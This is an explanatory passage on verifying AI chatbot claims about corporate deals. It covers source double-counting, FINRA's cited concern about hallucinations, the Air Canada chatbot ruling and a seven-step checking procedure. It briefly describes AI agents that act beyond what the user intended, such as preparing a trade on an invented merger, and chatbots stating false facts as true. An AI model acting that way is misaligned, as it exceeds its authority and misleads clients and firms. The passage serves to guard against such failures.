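The rule also gives too high a probability if the user counts a copy of a report as a second source. Suppose a news report of the deal would appear 70% of the time if the deal were real and 10% of the time if it were not. One report raises the probability that the deal is real from 30% to 75%. Counting a copy as independent would raise it again, to 95%, although the user has learned nothing new.

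### Firms that rely on the answer

A bank or brokerage that reports an invented deal to clients has more at stake than a curious user. According to PYMNTS, the 2026 oversight report from FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, identifies hallucinations as a compliance concern and defines them as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact. The report also warns firms to develop procedures for AI agents that may act beyond what the user intended.

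These concerns combine when an agent can act on a corporate event it reads about. An agent that "finds" a merger that never happened can update a client's file or prepare a trade, which can lead to a transaction before anyone questions the claim. One sensible safeguard would be to require the agent to provide a link to a primary record, and a person to open it, before the agent can continue. This safeguard applies FINRA's concern, but PYMNTS does not describe it as a FINRA rule.

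A company may also be held liable for false information from its own chatbot. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer 812.02 Canadian dollars after its chatbot had described a nonexistent refund for bereaved travellers. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

### A procedure in order of cost

1. Split the claim into its parties, date, amount and status. "Agreed to buy" and "bought" are different claims. Note whether the event is later than the model's training cutoff.
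2. Open any link the chatbot gives and find the sentence that supports each part. A page about the right company is not enough.
3. If there is no usable link, ask an open question in several fresh sessions with search and memory turned off. If the answers differ, don't rely on the details. If they agree, continue checking.
4. Look for an announcement on each party's own website, found independently of the chatbot's link. For a board seat, check the company's announcement as well as the director's biography.
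5. Work out whether the event required a filing and whether the deadline has passed. Then search EDGAR or the relevant company register under the company's legal name and any former names.
6. Trace news reports and database entries back to their origin, and count those with the same origin once.
7. If the claim still matters, ask one of the parties. This takes longest, but for a small private deal it may be the only check that can give a definite no.

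If the search finds nothing and the event required no filing, "unconfirmed" is the accurate label. A report writer can leave such a claim out without proving it false.
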